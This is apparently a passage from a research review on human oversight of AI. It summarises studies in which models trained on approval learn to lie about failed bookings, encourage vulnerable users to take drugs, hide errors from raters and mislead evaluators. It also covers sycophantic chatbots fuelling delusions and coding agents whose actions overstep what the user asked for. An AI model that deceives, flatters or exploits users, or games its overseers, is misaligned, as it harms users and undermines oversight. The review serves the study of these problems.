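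But people's values do change. As people age, they tend to give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships. A society's average can also stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. Even a lasting value may not help much with a particular decision. For example, Alice could care about her health for 40 years, and that still wouldn't settle whether she should have fries tonight.

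### How long persuasion lasts

Researchers need a control group to measure how an AI system changes people's opinions. Random inconsistency affects both groups, so it shouldn't produce an average difference between them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation and rated it again. Some participants talked with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, while the control group talked with an AI system about something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

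The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than every group of people tested. They beat elite debaters by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1), largely because they supplied more information. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

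The researchers followed up in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments gave new ratings. The table shows the average shift in points, relative to the control group, for the conversations the follow-up covered.

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

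At follow-up, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human were equally likely to return for it.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

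These experiments measured opinions about policies and one small act of generosity, not values. Someone can change her mind about a policy after learning what it costs and still care about the same things. The AI relied on factual claims, which fits that explanation, although false claims can change opinions in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI changed people's moral stance, so moral views may be open to influence too. They also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, which matters for an assistant like Alice's because she might talk to it every day.

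People can also make worse choices without noticing the influence. In an experiment reported in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If one person in five would otherwise have chosen badly, a fivefold rise in the odds would increase that to more than half. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a system has not influenced her judgement.

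*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how well they work, in experiments on policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Jiang and colleagues note that research with 10,101 participants found that frequency does not reliably predict effectiveness, so a developer who counts manipulative messages may misjudge how much a model changes people.

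### Training on user approval

Hackenburg's team told its models to persuade. Carroll and colleagues' theory of influence incentives predicts that a model could learn to manipulate users without being told to, if training rewards it for user approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

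The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, which were also language models, mostly another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their feedback served as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the cycle then repeated with the updated model.

In one setting, the assistant failed to book a ticket, but the user couldn't see the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them to give in because they approved of those replies.

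Few real users would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only some users vulnerable. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users seemed independent. When just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest.

A simple calculation shows why such a small share can be enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement scores 1 point more than honest advice with them and 1 point less with everyone else. Encouraging everyone would then score 0.96 points less per conversation, on average, than honest advice. But if a model can distinguish the two groups, it can encourage only the vulnerable users and give everyone else honest advice, which scores higher than giving everyone honest advice. This is true however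 few vulnerable users there are, provided that training includes enough of them for the model to learn from.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none at all for the therapy model trained with a group of users in which 2% were vulnerable.

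The same training also produced harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, and the therapy conversations lasted a single exchange. Williams and colleagues therefore show that a model can learn to exploit a weakness it finds in a user, but not that it changes what a person wants over time.

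### Later experiments

The closest later test changes the information the model has about its users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users, with the user's emotional reaction as the reward. They varied, from 0% to 50%, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, and judged its answers against the community's verdicts.

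When the model had no information about what users wanted, it sided more often with everyone after training with validation-seeking users, though it could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't. Before training, it sided with people who were at fault in 34% of cases. This rate rose by about 3 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 4.1) for every 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seeking users in training, or by about 4 points when scored by a second AI judge. Training without such users left the rate unchanged.

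Asking the model for honesty made little difference. Across the six training runs in which at least a quarter of users wanted reassurance, the model's support for people at fault rose by 13 points when they made no request and by 11 points when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong. Training on users who wanted reassurance therefore made the model less frank with users who wanted a frank answer.

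When Zhang's team stated each user's goal during training, the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found reappeared. The model sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became less willing to side with other users who were at fault. Hiding users' goals prevented most of the targeting but spread a milder version of the problem to everyone. The team also compared six publicly released models trained for empathy with the models they came from. Five had become more likely to endorse people who were at fault and had asked for honesty, although these models also differed in their data and training methods.

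Training a model to win an audience's approval can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on messages that won over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading or harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so training on a simulated audience made the pitches somewhat more appealing to real people.

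These training experiments all used fairly small models and simulated feedback, which may exaggerate the problem. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people in real conversations are less sycophantic than the models they talk to, while simulated users are more sycophantic than the models. A simulated user that agrees too readily may also be too quick to reward a model for agreeing.

Jiang and colleagues tested 15 newer models without training them, giving each a hidden business goal, such as persuading an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen pushed the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do so. The nine open-source models gave exploitative replies 10.4 percentage points more often (95% interval 8.3 to 12.4) when customers mentioned financial strain than when they said money was no problem. Models differed greatly, and GPT-6.1-sol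 pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The study shows that many current models will exploit a customer's vulnerability to serve an operator's goal, but it does not measure how real customers would respond.

### Where the assumptions hold

A designer can reasonably treat clear preferences as stable for a couple of weeks, and broad values as fairly stable for years. But when a person values two options almost equally, she may reverse her choice within days without having changed in any lasting way. If the choice is only about her own dinner, she loses little whichever answer a system acts on. But if she is choosing who gets a kidney, her indecision can seriously harm someone else, so the system should ask her again or ask other people as well.

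The assumption that the system leaves a person unchanged is weaker. One conversation with a persuasive AI can move an opinion by more than a tenth of the scale, though most of the shift fades within months. Developers who collect ratings at the end of a conversation are therefore asking people when the conversation's influence is probably strongest. Asking again some weeks later would better show what a person thinks once that influence has worn off, but not if she talked to the same system every day in between.

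These experiments give no reason to assume that people's preferences stay fixed over months of regular use, and they don't estimate how far preferences move. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use different assistants for several months and measuring their opinions and values before the trial and well after it ends. Until then, training an assistant on its regular users' approval means assuming that their preferences stay fixed, which is the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

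## Are people competent to oversee AI systems?

Overseers sometimes approve bad work, as Alice might approve a meal plan that is bad for her kidneys. How often this happens depends partly on what overseers can see and how well they judge it.

### What raters don't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a system did. In the main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the failure.

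The rater in this model is Boltzmann-rational, as usual, but she judges by what she believes happened. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it trains the system to maximise how good its work looks to her, which can differ from how good it is.

Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. An installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 points to the user, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 (because she won't know to fix it), and not trying 0. Installing openly is therefore worth 3 on average, and hiding errors is worth 2. When the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a probability p that it conceals a failure, so she values a silent log at −6p. To her, hiding errors appears to be worth:

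0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6p) = 5 − 3p

This estimate is more than 3 whenever p is below two-thirds. A rater who suspects a hidden failure only 10% of the time would value hiding errors at 4.7, and her feedback would teach the assistant to hide them. If she knew that the assistant always hid its errors, p would be 1 and her estimate would be correct. Lang and colleagues find that, in general, a perfect reasoner who knows exactly how the system behaves will estimate correctly, but they call that case unrealistic.

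Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation prints nothing unless the assistant requests a long log, which the user would rather not read. A rater who takes the lack of output to mean that the assistant did nothing will teach it to print the log every time. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

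The paper calls these two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. In deceptive inflation, a system looks better than the alternative while making raters overestimate its results more. In overjustification, it makes raters underestimate its results less, but the results themselves get worse. The proof that at least one of them must occur is short. On average:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

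A system that is best by apparent value but not by true value has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. Raters must therefore overestimate the first system more than the other, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The proof also covers direct preference optimisation.

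A designer who knew what each rater believed could correct for it. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this correction produced the best behaviour in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those results to luck. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had been ready to hide errors. Developers could not learn how much the user minded from any number of comparisons. Real raters would be harder to model, since nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complicated computer system. Developers could instead pay for some ratings from people who see everything, or let raters question the system about what it did.

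### Convincing wrong answers

A rater who sees everything may still lack the time or skill to assess it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with 45 people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Thirty-five experienced readers read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

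For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another that learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
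|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. With the first reward, people did worse than chance.

Evaluators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain the change. It also wasn't due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes, depending on the reward. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the change.

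After RLHF, the reading-comprehension models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The coding models' programs became harder to read. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58% of the official tests. The one written after RLHF passed 27%, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

The programming result is partly due to the design, because the reward imitated a hasty checker. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, since developers widely use that kind of data. Giving raters more time may not be enough, because the judgements behind the first reward came from people with no time limit. But these models had only about 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, argue better for the ones it makes, or both, and Wen and colleagues can't say which effect would be larger.

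They also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Their method did little better than guessing, so methods that catch deliberately planted deception may not catch deception that a model picks up in ordinary training.

### When a reliable system gets worse

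Overseers also have to catch mistakes once a system is in use, and it may have worked well for months before it fails. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. More than a third of the group were final-year medical students. The researchers told all the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

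Each physician went through four rounds of ten recordings. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first round, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last round, the researchers also paired the sound of one recording with the image of another, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first round to 58% in the last. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last round, they must have accepted its wrong answer about 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

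Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. A person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first round, the physicians were less accurate than the AI advising them, so they failed the first standard. In later rounds they did better than the AI but worse than unaided physicians, so they failed the second.

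Half the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. In the last round, this group scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The researchers had expected classifying first to help, since people who have already formed a view should find it easier to notice a bad suggestion.

The group's unaided answers were no less accurate at the end than at the start, so the physicians could still hear what was wrong. But they lost confidence in those answers before they lost trust in the AI. The tentative explanation is that the advertised 96% accuracy made them doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. If so, making people think first doesn't help unless they also have a reason to believe their own answer.

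The experiment has limits. The AI got worse quickly and always in the same order, and the mismatched images make the last round hard to interpret. Physicians in a clinic would know more about the patient, but they would also be busier and more tired.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine out of ten studies. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians received advice on written cases. The physicians made a harmful choice 49.4% of the time when someone had deliberately steered the advice towards it, and 2.0% of the time when the advice was sound. Two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

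Feedback may not solve the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who weren't. Physicians treated the patients and saw the results, which were enough to show that both groups responded equally well. They still struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

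These findings don't show that AI advice makes doctors worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that AI helped doctors detect more in breast screening and colonoscopy. It describes the evidence of harm from relying on AI as limited and insufficient to establish how often such harm occurs in routine practice, how large it is or how long it lasts.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

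Software developers now make oversight decisions dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models write and run software, traditionally asks permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

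If 97% of commands are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better measure is how often people stop commands they should stop, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

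The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to promote a feature that replaces these requests. Even so, the result is far from what a safeguard needs. The test also didn't measure how often people refuse good commands, which is the other error rate that matters for deciding when a machine should defer.

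Skipping the check can be a reasonable choice for an individual. If reading a command properly takes 20 seconds and one in 5,000 is dangerous, a user would spend about 28 hours reading for each dangerous command she found. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model rather than measurements to describe how such choices could add up to a shared habit of checking too little, which lowers standards for everyone.

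Many users have stopped reviewing commands one at a time. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on an Anthropic study, new users let the tool approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. Perhaps they are replacing routine approval with more selective supervision. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

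### How oversight might wear down the overseer

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an *irony of automation*. As a machine takes over more of a job, the human operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, but still has to step in when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, extends this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer."

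Some researchers point out that the user of an agent is trying to get her own work done while checking a stream of plans, commands and explanations that arrives faster than she can read it. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes some tests. Because she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill she needs to notice mistakes, and a beginner may never acquire it.

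The argument then returns to training. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work, a tired user's quick approval counts as much as a careful one. Training could then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user less careful. A model might also learn which failures people rarely inspect. The evidence for these steps varies:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
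|---|---|
| People pay less attention as requests accumulate | Measured in Anthropic's test, though each tester saw only one dangerous command |
| People accept a system's mistakes | Measured in several medical experiments |
| Long use weakens the skills needed for checking | Suggestive, from one before-and-after study of colonoscopy, users' own reports and early brain recordings of people writing essays |
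| Training on human judgements makes wrong outputs more convincing | Measured in small models, with evaluators who had little time |
| Approvals from worn-down users make later models harder to oversee | Conjecture |

The colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring lost skill, or *deskilling*. It covered 1,443 procedures that doctors performed without AI. According to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, detection fell by about 6 percentage points after the doctors had become used to working with AI. But they were also performing more procedures in total, so fatigue could explain some of the decline.

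Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe the full loop only as a possibility, and several things could interrupt it. An AI developer can ignore approvals from long sessions, or compare them with an independent check of the work. Paid raters who judge outputs in short shifts are in a different position from a programmer approving her hundredth command. Researchers could test the conjecture by training one model on approvals from early in people's sessions and another on later approvals, then measuring how often fresh reviewers catch each model's mistakes.

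One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. The paper answers that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to keep up. Anthropic's test covered single sessions, so it can't show whether people improve over months, though the higher interruption rate among experienced users is at least compatible with some learning.

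Another objection is that better-aligned systems will need less oversight. That may be true, but people would still need a way to tell whether a system was well aligned. If they relied on their own approval of its work, they would face the problem that Wen and colleagues found, in which approval rises without any gain in correctness.

### Using AI to check AI

If a person can't assess an AI system's work alone, another AI system might help. In *debate*, two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The judge should find flaws in an argument more easily when an opponent has a reason to point them out. Wen and colleagues list debate as one possible aid for human evaluators, along with AI-written critiques and test cases. They cite a paper by Khan and colleagues whose title states its conclusion, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

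They caution that researchers have rarely tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors. The first reward in the reading experiment was based on human judgements from the debate study by Khan and colleagues, and it taught a model to argue convincingly for wrong answers. That model had no opponent, so the experiment can't show whether one would have exposed its invented evidence. A fair test would give human judges outputs from a model that had already learned to mislead people, with and without a second model arguing against it.

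Automated checks on actions have been tested more directly. Anthropic ran its *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user, on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 89.0% of them. People blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, an even smaller share than they blocked of the whole set. Adding these inattentive reviewers to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only to 89.6%.

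The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to mislead it into approving something, as Wen's models misled people. But the classifier still has to work out what the user meant. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to some code, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

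Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated checker may also share blind spots with the agent it checks, especially if the same company built both.

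### Fewer requests, breaks and training

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People may engage more with a plan because it concerns what they want, which they know better than the agent does. A permission request requires them to assess a technical risk in the middle of other work. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error, though, since she might have changed her mind.

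Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend asking for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, grouping related actions into one review, and leaving routine checks to machines. Their advice fits the evidence that people pay less attention as requests accumulate. But fewer requests alone wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

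The paper also recommends that people record their own view before seeing the system's. The heart-sound trial is evidence against using this to catch errors, at least for that task. Schlicker and colleagues think it might still help physicians keep their skills.

It seems sensible to give people breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI, but none of these experiments tested whether these measures restore people's ability to catch errors. Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough, since *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

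A more promising idea is to plant known errors and see whether overseers catch them. An organisation could then give an overseer a break or move her to other work when her catch rate fell, without relying on her to notice that she was tired. Planted errors would also show how much protection her approval provides, which approval rates don't show. However, employers could use the results to judge staff, and people might learn to spot the planted errors while still missing real ones.

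Users may also resist measures that slow them down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi mention early evidence that people dislike designs that keep them from relying too much on AI. A company that optimises for user satisfaction would then have a reason to remove the features that keep its users alert.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse what the system does. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

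The demand that overseers stay alert to automation bias is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments, because knowing about a bias doesn't reliably prevent it. An organisation could appoint a qualified person, warn her about automation bias and give her a stop button, and she might still miss most failures. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

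They propose spreading oversight across at least three layers. A radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient, developers might watch for a decline across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to have the model retrained. The second layer could have caught the failure that the physicians missed. Over ten recordings, an AI that is right 60% of the time makes about three more mistakes than one that is right 90% of the time, which is easy to overlook. Over 1,000 recordings, it makes about 300 more, and a hospital that compared the AI's outputs with confirmed diagnoses would almost certainly notice.

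Monitoring of this kind works only after some patients have received wrong results, and it can't stop a single command that deletes a company's data. Somebody or something still has to check rare and irreversible actions before the system takes them. Monitoring also requires an organisation that sees many cases. Alice sees only her own meal plans, so she depends on the company behind her assistant to notice that it has started giving bad advice to people with kidney disease.

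## What should a system do when the person is unwell, coerced or absent?

Suppose Alice has barely slept for four days. At three in the morning she tells her assistant that she has found a hidden pattern in share prices. She orders it to put all her savings into one company and to decline any calls from her sister. She may be right about the shares, or she may be at the start of a manic episode. The assistant would also receive the same words if someone were standing over her and dictating them, or if a thief had her phone.

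Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition can describe what is wrong in several of these cases. If Alice is manic, her belief about the shares is probably false. If someone is coercing her, she may understand everything and still send an order she doesn't want the assistant to follow.

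An assistant can also help to cause the condition it later has to respond to, which is the best-documented part of the problem.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at the time at about 500 million. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

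The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's first, shorter explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

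Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users liked it, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will block a release over problems of this kind even when users' ratings are good.

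Experiments with simulated users had suggested that training on approval could produce manipulative models. The GPT-4o update is evidence that something similar can happen in a product with real users. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's account also includes no figures on whether anyone's beliefs or health got worse.

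### Reports of delusions

The most vivid evidence of harm to users comes from individual cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

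A campaign group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases. Press reports link serious ones to at least 14 deaths. These counts establish that people have become deluded during long conversations with chatbots, and transcripts can show a chatbot encouraging the delusions. Neither can show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Torres was evidently already taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality. People in the early stages of an illness may also talk to a chatbot more, so illness may lead to long conversations as well as result from them.

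OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for the company's whole user base. The table applies them to the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Sharma and colleagues cite.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
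| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can substantially change figures this low. The figures measure how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT. Without a comparison group of similar people who don't use it, they can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. But they show that even at these low rates, a company with this many users can't treat an unwell principal as a rare exception.

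### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, studied what the assistant does in such conversations. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the assistant would distort the user's picture of reality, make her moral judgements for her, or take over decisions that ought to express her values. Software then grouped and summarised similar conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read private messages.

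Severe risk of a distorted picture of reality was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In roughly one in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. The team estimates that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

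In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them. The assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users built on each confirmation. Most conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality escalated in this way. The assistant agreed with users' existing beliefs, or claimed certainty about things nobody could know, such as an absent person's thoughts, far more often than it made up facts, which it seldom did.

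The team also looked for signs that the risk had turned into harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had acted on it, by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the assistant had written, and then regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report regret.

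Ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where the harm involved the user's own actions or value judgements, which people often recognised and regretted.

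The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, picking the reply it scored highest from up to 32 barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. This is less alarming than the ratings, but the reward model would have to make such answers rarer to work as a safeguard.

The study is better evidence of how assistants behave than of how they affect people. Vulnerable users had riskier conversations, but vulnerability could lead people to seek agreement, make the assistant more likely to give it, or both. The study analyzed each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone over time. The test of the rating model was also fairly lenient. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that standard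 counts "severe" and "moderate" as agreement. Problems became more frequent during 2025 in the conversations that users rated, but the study can't show whether the models, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

### A model of a delusional spiral

None of this evidence isolates the effect of agreement. Chandra and colleagues try to do so with a mathematical model in which a chatbot talks to a user who reasons by Bayes' rule. The user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking them equally likely. In the simulations the vaccines are safe. Every round has four steps:

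1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the false claim.
3. The chatbot picks something to tell her. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
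4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

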